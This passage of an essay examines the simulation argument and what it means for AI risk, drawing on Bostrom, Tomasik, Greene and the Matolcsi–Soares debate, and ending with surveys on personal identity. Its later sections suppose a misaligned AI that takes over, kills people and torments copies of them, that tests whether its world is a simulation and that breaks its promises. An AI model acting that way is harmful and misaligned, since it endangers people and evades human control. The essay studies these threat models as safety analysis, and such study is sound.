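Greene, in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, conservatively estimates that a single advanced computer could simulate all of human history a million times a second. If only 1% of civilisations become posthuman (f), only 1% of those run ancestor simulations (g), and each of these runs a million (n), then f × g × n is 100, and 99% of people with experiences like ours live in simulations. With a million simulations each, the share falls below half only if fewer than one civilisation in a million both becomes posthuman and runs ancestor simulations.

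### Knowing the world but not one's place in it

Bostrom's argument relies on self-locating uncertainty, like that of the physicist in Tegmark's example who knew everything about the experiment except which room she had woken up in. Suppose a woman wakes up in a windowless room and reads a truthful note saying that 100 people are reading the same note in identical rooms, and that 99 of them are simulated.

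Under Bostrom's "bland indifference principle", she should be 99% confident that she is simulated. In general, if a share x of the people with experiences like hers live in simulations, and she has no information about which of them she is, her credence that she lives in one should be x. If everyone in the rooms followed this rule and bet on being simulated, 99 of the 100 would win.

The philosopher Brian Weatherson objects in *Are You a Sim?* that specific information about oneself should take precedence over the general proportion of people who are simulated. Someone wondering whether she is simulated might point to a crack in her kitchen ceiling. Future historians will have no record of it, so nobody they simulate will see exactly that crack, and she can't be one of their simulations.

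*A Stranger Priority?* (Carlsmith 2022) defends a version of the argument that avoids this problem. This version assumes only that most people of her general kind are simulated, then compares how likely the rest of her evidence would be if she were simulated and if she were real. She would see a ceiling either way, and this crack was no more likely in a real kitchen than in a simulated one, so it gives her no reason to think that she is real.

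Another objection is that if the world is simulated, what we know about computers may be false outside the simulation. Bostrom replies that in that case we live in a simulation, which is one of his three alternatives. If the world is not simulated, our evidence about computers is sound and the argument holds.

People also disagree about whether a person's own existence is evidence for a world with many observers. In Carlsmith's example, God tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads and a million if it lands tails. Suppose one of the people created wakes up and learns of this setup. Under the self-sampling assumption, her probability of heads should be one half. Under the self-indication assumption, it should be about one in a million, because that assumption gives more weight to worlds that contain more people in her position.

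Carlsmith prefers the self-indication assumption, which also seems to favour worlds full of simulated people. The self-sampling assumption gives a different reason to doubt that humanity has a long future. It leads to the "doomsday argument" that we should expect humanity to end sooner, because we would be surprisingly early members of it if its future population were vast.

### Published credences and criticisms

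Bostrom gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but usually avoids stating a number because it might seem more precise than it is. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* attributes a figure of about 20% to a 2005 paper of his and reports that Chalmers suggested roughly 25% in 2022. Greene reads Bostrom as dividing his confidence equally among the three alternatives, which would give the simulation hypothesis a probability of one in three. These figures mostly reflect how little evidence favours any of the alternatives. Bostrom notes that many people find one alternative obviously true but disagree about which, and he thinks many of them are overconfident.

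The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that we are almost certainly simulated. Even if we aren't, he says, we should expect far more simulated people than real ones, because our descendants might create so many. Anyone who expects that should conclude that they are probably simulated. Carlsmith replies that we need not expect many simulated people if we are real, because being real is evidence that simulations are rare.

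Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody runs simulations and a 50% chance that there are a million simulated people for every real one. The average is 500,000 simulated people for each real one. But a woman who learned that she was real would become almost certain that nobody runs simulations, because if they were common, she would have had only about a one in a million chance of being real. Her average would then fall to about one simulated person for each real one. Before learning that she is real, she has about a 50% chance of being simulated, well short of Thomas's near certainty.

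Harris argues in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that posthuman civilisations would be too afraid to run ancestor simulations. If they are simulated themselves, their simulations might overload the computer running them all or prompt its owners to shut it down. Even if one layer of simulations is harmless, the people in it may run their own, until some layer exceeds what the original computer can support. Harris expects advanced civilisations to be careful, since they must have survived other dangers. Each can also reduce this risk on its own, whereas nuclear disarmament depends on other countries.

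The argument requires almost every civilisation to refrain from running simulations. If each civilisation that ignores the danger runs a million simulations, one such civilisation in a million is enough to make half of all people simulated. The argument's success would also weaken the motive it relies on, because if every civilisation refrained out of fear, nobody would be simulated and the fear would be unfounded.

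### Hanson's advice

In *How To Live In A Simulation*, the economist Robin Hanson (2001) asks how someone who wants the usual things, such as a long life and the good opinion of others, should live if she might be simulated. He expects future people to create simulations for much the same reasons as people do now, perhaps mostly for entertainment. He imagines a one-night simulation of a party at the turn of the millennium, created so that a visitor from the future can attend. If the visitor goes out into the city, the simulators might erase the people at the party and create others in the street. A simulated guest would have no reason to save for retirement or to help the poor in Ethiopia, because she will never retire and her simulation doesn't include Ethiopia.

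Nobody can know that they are at such a party, but Hanson thinks other possible simulations support similar conclusions. If few simulations run through all of history, ours is more likely to end soon, so we should care less about our own future and humanity's. If simulators save money by filling distant places with crude imitations of people, we should care less about how our actions affect the rest of the world. Hanson also advises being entertaining, keeping famous people interested and taking part in pivotal events.

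Hanson adds that simulators may lose interest once an important event is over, so someone who wants to live might try to keep it going. The arrival of superintelligence would be an obvious example, and people in a simulation would then have a reason to prolong the years before it. All of this advice assumes that other things are equal. Bostrom considers Hanson's points quite weak and thinks other considerations outweigh some of them. He recommends brushing your teeth, getting enough sleep and being kind, whether or not the world is simulated.

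The effect of the advice depends on the decision. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 25% chance that she is in a simulation, and that any such simulation has a 2% chance of ending each year. Money saved for 30 years from now is then worth about 11% less to her, because the simulation may have ended by then. If half of the strangers in a simulation are mindless imitations, the expected value of helping a stranger falls by an eighth.

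Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years of life after a successful AI launch applies to a person only if she is real. If she is simulated, she would have about 48 years on average before the simulation ended or she died. Weighted by the probability of each case, success is worth about 1,060 years to her, and cutting the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth 10.6 years instead of 14. Nearly 99% of the 1,060 years come from the possibility that she is real, so her best launch date hardly changes.

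### An AI catastrophe inside a simulation

A simulation might be especially likely to end when superintelligence is launched, rather than facing the same risk every year. In a 2001 mailing-list exchange, Hanson thought any one simulation was very unlikely to continue until the people in it began running large simulations of their own. Robert Bradbury disagreed, suggesting that simulators might want to learn how many civilisations survive the arrival of such technology, and would have to keep their simulations running long enough to find out.

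If the simulators end the simulation when the AI is launched, whatever the outcome, preventing misaligned AI doesn't lengthen a simulated woman's life, though it might spare her a painful death. She could live longer only by delaying the launch. If they end the simulation on a fixed date, even a delay wouldn't extend her life. But if they keep successful worlds running and abandon ruined ones, she has an ordinary reason to fear a catastrophe, though she has fewer years to lose if the simulation will probably end later anyway.

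Bostrom mentions that simulators could also repair an error by rerunning the world from a save point. If they did this after a catastrophe, someone with all the woman's memories up to the save point would go on living. On psychological accounts of identity, this would be like restoring her from a backup, and she would lose only the time since the save. But if the simulators changed nothing, the second run might end in the same catastrophe.

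A third possibility is that she continues elsewhere. Bostrom says that an afterlife in another simulation, or at another level of reality, would be a real possibility, and that the people in a simulated civilisation could survive its end. Greene thinks hoping for an upload to paradise is close to speculative theology, because nobody can predict what simulators would believe about morality. After a catastrophe, the simulators might move everyone, or only people whose conduct they approved of, and they might move people somewhere worse.

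| What the simulators do | What the simulated woman gains if AI doesn't kill her |
|---|---|
| End the run at the launch in any case | No extra life |
| Keep successful worlds running | The years until the simulation ends |
| Restart after a catastrophe | The time since the last save, if the restored person is her |
| Move people elsewhere after a catastrophe | Possibly nothing, if life there is at least as good |

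Only guesses about the simulators' motives and comparisons with today's software support any of these possibilities. No observation favours one possibility over another, so together they give a self-interested person little reason to worry less about AI.

### Tomasik's calculation

For an impartial person, the chance of being simulated might change what is worth working on. Brian Tomasik, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, compares helping those alive now with trying to improve the distant future. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, points out that if many simulated copies of a person make the same choices, each of them helps the people and animals around them. But only the unsimulated copy is likely to affect a vast future, because simulating one would take enormous computing power. (He assumes that identical copies count separately, a question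 that arose with duplicates in infinite universes.)

As a negative utilitarian, Tomasik gives priority to reducing suffering and would probably prefer that nobody colonised space. But his calculation applies to any attempt to influence the long term. It uses five quantities:

- E is the total experience of the people and animals on Earth in the near term, perhaps the next century or two.
- N is the average amount of experience that a civilisation creates in its long future.
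- T measures how much more it matters to influence a unit of experience in the far future than one today.
- D is a reduction for how much harder it is to influence the far future and to know whether the influence is good.
- F is the share of future experience that belongs to simulations of planets about to colonise space.

Civilisations devote N × F of their future experience, on average, to simulating planets like ours. Each such planet contains about E, so there are N × F/E simulated planets for every real one. If civilisations simulate each kind of planet in proportion to how common it is, the chance that someone who seems to live on Earth really does is

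P = E/(E + N × F).

Work on the long term pays off only if she is on the real Earth, so its value is proportional to P × N × T × D. Short-term help has a value of E whether she is simulated or not. The ratio of long-term to short-term value is therefore

L/S = P × N × T × D/E = T × D/(E/N + F).

Suppose the future turns out to be ten times larger than expected. There is ten times as much to influence, but there are also ten times as many simulated Earths, so the chance of being on the real one is about a tenth of what it was. The two changes cancel. E/N may be less than 10^-30, far too small to matter unless F is similarly tiny, and what remains is

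L/S ≈ T × D/F.

Tomasik sets T at 10,000, in case a small part of the future contains experiences far more intense than ours. He sets D at 0.001. One factor of ten reflects how hard it is to know whether an action will do good or harm in the far future, and a factor of 100 reflects the chance that later generations or AI systems will undo its effects. For F he uses one in a million, by supposing that one ten-thousandth of future experience belongs to ancestor simulations and that 1% of those depict the period just before space colonisation. The result is

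10^4 × 10^-3/10^-6 = 10^7.

By Tomasik's estimates, influencing the far future is still ten million times as valuable as helping in the short term, though some people would put the figure at 10^30. He stresses that his inputs are rough and that other values could make short-term help more valuable. Raising F alone could not do this, because F is a share and can't exceed 1, while T × D is 10. With his other estimates unchanged, influencing the far future would always be at least about ten times as valuable. If T were only 1, short-term help would be more valuable when F was above 0.001, which is a thousand times his estimate.

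Tomasik accepts that D may be too pessimistic for people who want to prevent extinction. Later generations could abandon the values that someone promotes today, but this drift doesn't threaten efforts to prevent extinction in the same way. Preventing an AI catastrophe also helps in the short term, because it saves the people alive at the time, including those in any simulation that would have continued past the launch.

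### One copy or all of them

With these estimates and a future 10^30 times as large as the present, there would be 10^24 simulated Earths for each real one. The real Earth's influence on the future would still be worth ten million times as much as the short-term help on all the simulated ones combined. Tomasik quotes Michael Vassar's remark that someone who thinks he is Napoleon should act like Napoleon, even though most people who think so are in mental institutions, because his actions matter a great deal if he is right.

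A person can choose as if she were one of her copies, without knowing which, or she can choose for all of them at once, since they will all do the same thing. Tomasik shows that both methods give the same ratio when F is known. They can differ greatly when F is uncertain.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody runs simulations of planets like ours and a 50% chance that F is one in a million. A woman who decides for one copy, and doesn't treat her own existence as evidence for a larger population, has about an even chance of being real. Long-term work is then about 5 × 10^30 times as valuable as short-term help. If she decides for all her copies, she also counts the good they would do on the 10^24 simulated Earths that might exist, and the ratio falls to about 20 million. Deciding for one copy gives the same figure if she accepts the self-indication assumption, because it makes her almost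 certain that she is in a world with simulations.

Tomasik thinks she should decide for all her copies. On that view, the prospect of simulations makes short-term help more valuable without making the real Earth's future less important. Avoiding misaligned AI would still be a high priority, but its advantage over relieving suffering today would be much smaller. Carlsmith leaves open whether simulation arguments defeat the case for concentrating on the long term or only weaken it. He notes that the answer also depends on what short-term opportunities to help exist and how willing people are to act on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

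### Could running simulations end the world?

Greene imagines a computer scientist, Margaret, who writes a program to run millions of simulations of her own past. From the inside, a simulated life is indistinguishable from the real one, so she reasons that she is almost certainly simulated herself, unless the real Margaret never finishes the program or decides not to use it. To prevent endless layers of simulation, the program deletes any simulated Margaret who runs it and lets the others live out normal lives.

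Running the program is worth 1 to Margaret if she is real and −1 if she is simulated. Not running it is worth 0. If p is the probability that she is simulated, given that she runs it, the expected value of running it is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p.

The real Margaret and her simulated copies have the same reasons for and against running the program. If this Margaret decides to run it, the real one probably did too, so millions of simulated Margarets exist and p is close to 1. Running the program is therefore worth almost −1. Under evidential decision theory, which considers what a choice indicates as well as what it causes, she should not run it.

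In causal decision theory, only the effects of her choice matter, and some supporters of the theory think it gives her no stable answer. Running the program seems more dangerous the more certain she is that she will run it, and safer the more certain she is that she won't.

Humanity might one day face a similar choice. Programmers today usually terminate a program that enters an infinite loop or uses up a computer's memory, and simulators might do the same when simulated people begin running ancestor simulations. The simulators could change the simulation instead, but this might ruin it for studying what would have happened in real history. Greene doesn't claim to know what they would do. He relies on the principle that scientists shouldn't run an experiment unless it is exceedingly unlikely to destroy us. Only an extreme benefit could justify even a 0.001% risk that a particle collider would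 destroy the world.

If rational civilisations follow this advice, few ancestor simulations exist and we are probably not simulated. Greene recognises that this argument could fail if some simulators don't care about the danger, or if the technology becomes so cheap that individuals can use it.

He also warns against experiments that might reveal whether our world is simulated, such as a proposed search for irregularities in cosmic rays. He compares them to testing whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette, since a negative result would prove little and a positive one might make the simulation useless to its owners. Bostrom agrees that such a test would probably be unwise, but thinks simulators could easily fake the results.

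Greene's argument does not by itself favour delaying superintelligence. A superintelligent system could cure diseases without running an ancestor simulation, and Greene thinks ordinary computing carries less risk because its demands are limited and predictable. But Bostrom suggests that simulators might end a civilisation soon after it starts using too much computing power, whatever the purpose, in which case even perfectly aligned AI could trigger a shutdown.

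Alignment research wouldn't reduce the danger that launching an AI would get a simulated world shut down, so waiting for a safer launch wouldn't help. If any launch carried a fixed 10% chance of shutdown, a person's expected life after launch would fall by a tenth, but their best launch date in Bostrom's timing model would hardly change.

A shutdown would be as bad for a self-interested person as any other sudden death. An impartial person might find it much less bad than the destruction of the real Earth, because a simulated humanity probably had no vast future to lose. Greene notes this possible difference, and also that conscious beings would survive outside the simulation. He replies that even if we are real, much conscious life elsewhere in the universe would probably survive our destruction.

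### AI forecasts as evidence

If humanity seems close to building superintelligence, that might be a reason to think we live in a simulation. Bostrom says that if we approached technological maturity with no clear danger in sight, it would become less likely that civilisations nearly always die out first, and the other two alternatives in his simulation argument would become more likely. Someone who gave each of the three a probability of one third, and then ruled out early extinction, would raise her credence in being simulated to one half. Bostrom has also argued that the strongest evidence would come when we were about to switch on our own ancestor simulations.

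A forecast that superintelligence will arrive soon is much weaker evidence that we are simulated. The simulation argument depends on whether civilisations ever gain the ability to run ancestor simulations, so it matters little whether they gain it in 2030 or 2300. People who expect superintelligence soon also often think it might kill everyone. If AI destroys nearly every civilisation that builds it, extinction before a civilisation can run ancestor simulations becomes more likely. Misaligned AI might still run them after its makers were gone.

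Another reply, from Harris, is that as civilisations get closer to running ancestor simulations, they have more reason to consider the danger and refrain. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* adds that successfully running one could even be evidence that we are real, because many simulations may not allow the people in them to create their own.

Another argument is that living when we do is evidence that we are simulated. Tomasik expects simulators to be especially interested in the period just before space colonisation, because so much depends on it. Roughly 7% of all people ever born are alive today. If half of all simulated people lived in this period (an invented figure), a simulated person would be about seven times as likely as a real one to live now. Taking this into account would raise a 20% credence in being simulated to about 64%.

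That calculation treats a person as a random sample from everyone who has ever lived, which is disputed. Bostrom calls the reasoning murky in a similar case, where a very famous person wonders whether her unusual position means she is simulated. We also don't know which periods simulators would choose to simulate.

Even the full increase would have a limited effect on priorities. Suppose a woman would gain nothing from a successful launch if she were simulated. Cutting the catastrophe probability by one percentage point would then be worth about 11 years of life to her if her credence that she is simulated were 20%, and about five years if it were 64%. An impartial person who decides for one copy would reduce the value of protecting the far future by the same proportion, a little more than half.

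## Copies and simulations that future AI might make

The simulation argument concerns whether people already live in a computer simulation. A superintelligent AI might also make copies of people after it had taken over the world and killed them. It might do this to bring the dead back, to trade with someone who wanted the copies, to study them or to hurt them. For a self-interested person, a takeover could therefore be less bad than ordinary death or much worse.

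### Rebuilding the dead

Reconstructive uploading, as Chalmers calls it, would rebuild a mind from whatever records survive, and a well-preserved brain is probably the best record. In a 2025 survey of 312 neuroscientists by Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, about 70% agreed that the brain keeps long-term memories mainly in the connections between neurons and the strength of those connections. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that someone could in principle build a working emulation from a preserved brain. Nobody is close to doing this. In 2025, a large group of laboratories published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 500 million connections. A human brain has more than a million times that volume.

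Most people leave behind only writings, recordings and other people's memories of them. Language models can already imitate people fairly well from such material. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then had a model answer survey questions as each of them would. The model matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

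A model's ability to predict a person's answers is weak evidence that an imitation could continue anyone's life. Many people share the same opinions, so a model can predict a woman's answers from the sort of person she is without having any of her memories. A widow might chat for an hour with a program trained on her husband's letters and notice nothing wrong, but a good actor might fool her too. The program has to omit or invent whatever her husband never told anyone. Each missing yes-or-no detail doubles the number of possible people who fit the records, so 30 missing details leave more than a billion.

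One commenter on David Matolcsi's essay *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) suggests filling the gaps with quantum random numbers. The result would nearly always be the wrong person, but each branch would produce a different person. If people in every branch did this, everyone who had ever died would come back in some branch. The missing memories would still be generated by chance, as they are in Loew's Boltzmann duplicates, so this helps only someone who thinks survival needs no causal link to the past.

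A misaligned AI would also need a reason to keep the records. Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, suggests that it might scan human brains before killing everyone, in case it later met aliens who would buy the scans. Friendly aliens might then give the restored people somewhere to live. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 5% chance that this would happen after a catastrophe, and that the restored person would be her and live as long as the survivors of a successful launch. Reducing the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point is then worth 13.3 years to her instead of 14.

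### An offer to a young AI

Matolcsi's own proposal is meant to keep people alive in the first place. He traces the idea back to a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson on an online mailing list. It has four steps:

1. In some branches or worlds, a civilisation like ours succeeds in aligning AI and spreads through space. It spends a tiny part of its resources on simulating many societies that are about to build superintelligence.
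2. In some of these simulations a misaligned AI takes over. It is clever enough to defeat the simulated humans but can't yet tell that its world is a simulation.
3. If it leaves the humans alive and changes its own code so that it will never harm them, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. It must make this change before it tries to find out whether it is in a simulation.
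4. An AI that has just taken over the real world can't rule out that it is one of the simulated ones, so it has a reason to behave in the same way.

Let s be the probability the AI gives to being in such a simulation. Sparing humanity costs it one planet if its world is real and gains it ten if not. An AI that wants as many planets as possible should therefore spare humanity if

10 × s > 1 × (1 − s),

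which means that s must be above 1/11, or about 9%. Matolcsi expects s to be much higher, because a successful civilisation could run many simulations for every real AI in this position.

The AI's largest loss may be time. If it turned the whole Earth into factories, it could reach other galaxies sooner, and the expansion of the universe puts some of them out of reach each year. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million of the reachable universe, even if alien civilisations were also claiming space. He thinks enough people would want to save their families and friends for humanity to offer one part in ten million.

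Several commenters point out that the number of simulations makes no difference to an AI that cares about the total it gets across all branches. What matters to such an AI is how much humans pay where they succeed and how much it gives up where they fail. Let w be the share of the branch weight in which humans succeed, c the fraction of the universe they pay, and e the fraction the AI gives up. The bargain is worthwhile for the AI if

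w × c > (1 − w) × e.

With Matolcsi's figures for c and e, w must again be above 1/11. If humans succeeded in branches with only 1% of the total weight, they would have to give up about one part in a million. Matolcsi accepts the point but would run many simulations anyway, because the first AI to take over might not reason so consistently.

He also gives a rough scale of rewards:

| What the simulated AI does | Reward |
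|---|---|
| Leaves everyone alive and free | 10 planets |
| Also improves life on Earth in ways people accept | Up to 20 planets |
| Kills many people but leaves a free human population | Fewer than 10 planets, but at least 2 |
| Kills everyone but runs conscious uploads of them | 2 planets |
| Refuses | At best, a computer to run on |

Matolcsi offers the AI little for uploading people because he wants them to stay physically alive. If leaving them alive meant giving up more than the eight extra planets offered for it, the AI would do better to upload them, and on biological accounts of identity they would all die.

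### Would the AI accept?

Soares doubts that anyone could fool a superintelligence about which world it was in. The real world has far more computing power than any simulation humans could build, so the AI could test this by trying to solve problems too hard for a simulated computer, or by watching how financial markets reacted to its trades. Matolcsi replies that this is true of simulations built with today's technology, but that a civilisation with the resources of many galaxies could alter what the AI perceived and even how it reasoned.

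Soares also asks why simulators would reward an AI for kindness to humans rather than for building giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi answers that the descendants of a species like ours would have an obvious reason to simulate this moment in history. But the online essay *Our Reality* argues that a misaligned AI is probably simulating us to learn what kinds of other superintelligences it may meet in space. That AI would have no reason to reward another AI for sparing humans, and it might end the simulation once humans lost control.

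A victorious AI could also run simulations that rewarded young AIs for ignoring humans. Matolcsi thinks humans could offer larger rewards, because some humans would give up far more than one planet to save the Earth, whereas an AI that valued every planet equally would not.

The AI also has to keep the bargain. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its promises, because nobody could punish it for breaking them. Matolcsi's answer is to make the AI change its own code while it is still unsure whether it is in a simulation, so that it would spare people even after it became convinced that there were no simulators. But to make the change permanent, the AI would have to solve a version of the alignment problem for itself and its successors.

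### Seventy-five coin tosses

The bargain fails if humans succeed in too few branches. Soares warns that a 20% chance of success, like a 20% risk of catastrophe, need not mean that the outcome occurs in 20% of branches. If humans fail in nearly all branches, survival might require a long series of lucky quantum events.

He illustrates this with 75 fair coin tosses that must all come out right. The surviving branches would then have a weight of 2^-75, or about one in 4 × 10^22. The reachable universe contains roughly that many stars, so if the survivors traded away everything they owned, they would barely get one star for the people in the failed branches.

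Matolcsi and another commenter reply that a figure as low as 2^-75 is hard to reconcile with working on AI safety. Quantum events decades ago determined which people were born. If one researcher's career lowers the chance of a takeover by even one in ten billion, those events changed the odds of survival by trillions of times more than 2^-75. Someone who thought their work would lower the chance of a takeover by less than one in ten billion would do more good buying malaria bed nets.

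Soares answers that the tiny number applies only to doomed worlds, and that his work matters in the others. He chose 75 because that is the point where survivors can no longer trade for a star. He guesses that saving a doomed world starting today would take even more luck, but says he hasn't thought about it in detail. He thinks 75 lucky events starting 50 years ago would very probably be enough, since they could change who was born.

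This is a problem for anyone who hopes other versions of herself will give up resources to save her. Branches that separated from ours last year contain people almost exactly like her, but if our world is doomed, nearly all of those people are dead too. Branches that separated a century ago may contain many more survivors, but they are strangers to her and have an enormous number of failed worlds to save. Some people don't identify even with a version of themselves that has only just branched off. Soares describes a friend who tossed a quantum coin for a treat, lost, and was sad that a different person, in the other branch, would get to eat it.

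The bargain can save the woman even if the survivors aren't her, though. If the AI in her world expects strangers to compensate it, it spares her own body. A theory of identity is needed only if the survivors instead simulate the dead in the survivors' own branch, which Soares mentions as a method that would take fewer resources than compensating the AI. The woman would then have to regard as herself someone who woke up there with the same childhood and perhaps nearly all the same memories.

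Soares objected that survivors could never work out which failed civilisations had really existed, and so would waste most of their payments on imaginary ones. He withdrew this objection after a private discussion with Matolcsi, because survivors could wait until they came across a real civilisation about to launch a misaligned AI, and use that one. He also conceded that the share of aliens who would pay because of such a bargain is "not vanishingly small". He still thinks that many buyers would have purposes of their own, and that what happened to the people they bought would more likely be strange than pleasant.

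### Would the survivors pay?

Matolcsi wants to commit himself now because he expects to care less once the danger has passed. After a million years of safety, ten planets might seem too much to give up for people in another branch. A commenter doubts that such a promise would bind anyone, and compares it to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi thinks a rich adult might well keep a promise to spend one hundred-millionth of his fortune on comic books.

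The AI doesn't need to be sure that the simulators will keep their word. If it thinks there is a 50% chance they will, it should accept the original offer when s is above 1/6 instead of 1/11. Matolcsi also hopes that an AI that reads his essay will take it as evidence that some humans sincerely intended to keep their word.

He compares the arrangement to insurance. Civilisations that don't yet know whether they will succeed all resolve to help those that fail. Someone who makes this resolution learns that people who think the same way have probably made it too. Soares considers the connection between one person's resolution and the others' very slight. In his analogy, a child who sees a firefighter rescue someone may say that he would do the same if he were big and strong, but he deserves almost no credit for the rescue.

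### Survival without the future

Even a successful bargain would not make a takeover safe. Matolcsi expects an AI in a hurry to use weapons of mass destruction if they made its victory more certain, since losing a reward of a few planets would matter little compared with the rest of the universe. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), also thinks AIs might keep people alive because someone would compensate the AIs for it. But he adds that killing large numbers of people might make a takeover easier, or that an AI might do something to people that amounts to killing them. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. He thinks people would fight back, so they are unlikely to die merely as a side effect of the AI's industrial growth.

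The survivors might also gain little beyond their lives. Matolcsi asks the AI only to leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years and to stop them from destroying themselves. Bostrom's life expectancy of 1,400 years depends on new medicine. The AI would have to share it, or people would have to develop it without another superintelligence.

Suppose the bargain saves everyone in half of all takeovers. In Bostrom's model, cutting the probability of a takeover by one percentage point is normally worth 14 years to the average person. With the bargain, it is worth seven years if the AI shares its medicine, and 13.8 if survivors get only their ordinary 40 years. The medicine also matters for the best launch date. If the risk of takeover is 25% and falls by a tenth each year, the average person should normally wait just under three years. If the AI spared people in half of all takeovers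 and shared its medicine, the risk of death would be only 12.5% and the average person should launch at once. Without the medicine, the wait would hardly change.

For an impartial person who adds up future lives, the bargain makes almost no difference. Even on Bostrom's lower estimate of the future population, a takeover that spared everyone on Earth would destroy practically all the value at stake. Such a person might oppose the bargain, because humans would give up ten planets where they succeeded to save one where they failed. Matolcsi agrees that the bargain is bad for a total utilitarian and that losing the rest of the universe would be a huge tragedy. He supports it because he also doesn't want his friends and their children to die.

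### Copies that suffer

Matolcsi's plan could cause a great deal of suffering, since it would fill simulations with people living through an AI takeover. He would prefer the simulated humans to be unconscious, or to have willing actors play them. If neither is possible, he would give them an afterlife good enough to make them glad they had existed, and the simulated AI would have to end up glad too. He accepts that under this rule, an AI that was always miserable could infer that decent people would never have simulated it, conclude that its world was real, and kill everyone.

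A misaligned AI need not follow any such rule. The simulator in *Our Reality* lets conscious people suffer because their suffering is irrelevant to what it wants to know. Matolcsi also finds it plausible that an AI trained on human data would have strong preferences about what happens to humans, including some that people would find abhorrent.

Whether a self-interested woman should fear this depends on whether the copies would be continuations of her. Suppose that if an AI killed her, there would be a 1% chance that it would then make copies of her who suffered for 1,400 years, each year as bad as an ordinary year is good. The table shows what reducing the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth to her.

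| How she regards the copies | Value of the cut |
|---|---|
| None of them is her | 14 years |
| There is one copy, and it is her | 14.1 years |
| There are 1,000, and she expects to be one of them | 14.1 years |
| There are 1,000, and she counts each one's suffering as hers | 154 years |

Much worse suffering would matter even if there were only one copy. If each year of it were 100 times as bad as an ordinary year is good, the cut would be worth 28 years. The highest risk she should accept when choosing between launching now and never launching would fall from 97% to about 49%. An impartial person doesn't need to settle the question of identity, because the suffering is equally bad whoever the copies are.

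Records that could let a friendly AI revive a person, such as a frozen brain, could also let a hostile AI copy and torment her. If she values a good life after revival at 100 and permanent captivity at −1,000, as in the earlier examples, she should preserve her brain only if a good revival is more than ten times as likely as captivity. A poor imitation built from her letters would probably not be her, but it might still be someone who could suffer.

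### Roko's basilisk

The best-known argument of this kind comes from a 2010 LessWrong post by Roko. He imagined a future AI that would punish people who knew it might exist but did not help build it. If they were already dead, it could torture simulations of them. The prospect of punishment was supposed to make people work on the AI today. Yudkowsky deleted the post, which made it famous, and readers named the imagined AI after the basilisk, a monster that kills anyone who looks at it.

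There are several standard reasons to reject the argument. Once the AI exists, torturing anyone can't make it exist any sooner, so carrying out the threat would only waste resources. The AI might want to be the kind of agent that carries out such threats, but this helps it only if people give in. Soares makes a similar point about humans who hope to threaten an AI. An agent that gives in to threats invites more of them, while an agent known to ignore them gives nobody a reason to make them. (Matolcsi tries to avoid the problem by offering the AI a reward and leaving it no worse off if it refuses.)

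People today also can't examine an AI that doesn't exist yet, so they can't know which threats it would carry out. For every AI that would punish people for not helping, one can imagine another that would punish them for helping. The victims would also have to be continuations of the people the AI wanted to frighten, which would require far better records than most people will leave. Someone who still found the threat credible would have a strong selfish reason to stop anyone from building such an AI.

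## Surveys and experiments: what people believe and how they choose

Many of the arguments about AI and survival depend on what people believe about identity, and on how much they care about their own distant future, strangers and humanity. For example, a threat to torture copies of a woman frightens her only if she thinks the copies' pain would be hers. Surveys can show how common these beliefs and concerns are, but not which theory of identity is true. Experiments can show whether people who change their minds about the self also change what they do.

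### Philosophers on copies and uploads

In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, the philosophers Bourget and Chalmers put 100 questions to 1,785 English-speaking philosophers around the world. The figures below, from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, include everyone who accepted or leaned towards an answer. The remaining respondents gave other replies, and a few chose more than one answer.

| Question | Answers | Respondents |
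|---|---|---|
| What does personal identity consist in? | Psychological view 44%, biological view 19%, further fact 15% | 1,615 |
| Is a teletransporter that uses new matter survival or death? | Survival 35%, death 40% | 1,575 |
| Is replacing the brain with a digital emulation survival or death? | Survival 27%, death 54% | 1,016 |
| Would you choose immortality? | Yes 45%, no 41% | 1,113 |

In the 2009 survey, more philosophers had classed teletransportation as survival than as death. The two surveys covered different populations, and PhilPapers warns against comparing the results directly, so the difference doesn't show that philosophers have changed their minds.

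Far more philosophers favour a psychological view of identity than believe that a person would survive being uploaded. Some who favour the psychological view may think the same brain has to carry the memories, while others may doubt that a computer could be conscious. Among philosophers asked about future AI systems, 39% leaned towards thinking that some would be conscious and 27% leaned against.

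A woman with no firm view might take these philosophers' disagreement as a reason for doubt, though most of them do not specialise in personal identity and the majority could be wrong. About one in three of those who chose a side on uploading chose survival. If she gave uploading a one-in-three chance of preserving her, and it were the only way to reach the 1,400 years in Bostrom's model, a successful launch would give her about 470 expected years of life. Cutting the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point would then add 4.7 years to her life expectancy instead of 14.

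The answers about immortality cast some doubt on the assumption behind all the life-expectancy models that a longer life is better. But someone who would refuse to live forever might be glad to live for a thousand years, especially if she could stop whenever she liked.

### Monks who deny the self

Parfit found death less frightening once he stopped believing in a deep fact about identity. Buddhist teachers have long said that people who see there is no lasting self will lose their fear of death and become less selfish. In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) tested this by comparing Tibetan Buddhist monastics in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Indian Hindus, and with Americans, most of whom were Christian or had no religion.

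The researchers first asked 520 people how connected they felt to the person they would be in a week, a year and five years, on a scale from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). They also asked whether an essential core of the self stays the same throughout life. The monastics rejected a lasting self much more firmly than anyone else, and all of them rated their connection to the person they would be in five years at zero. On a separate checklist, 95% of them said that the absence of a lasting self helped them cope with the prospect of death.

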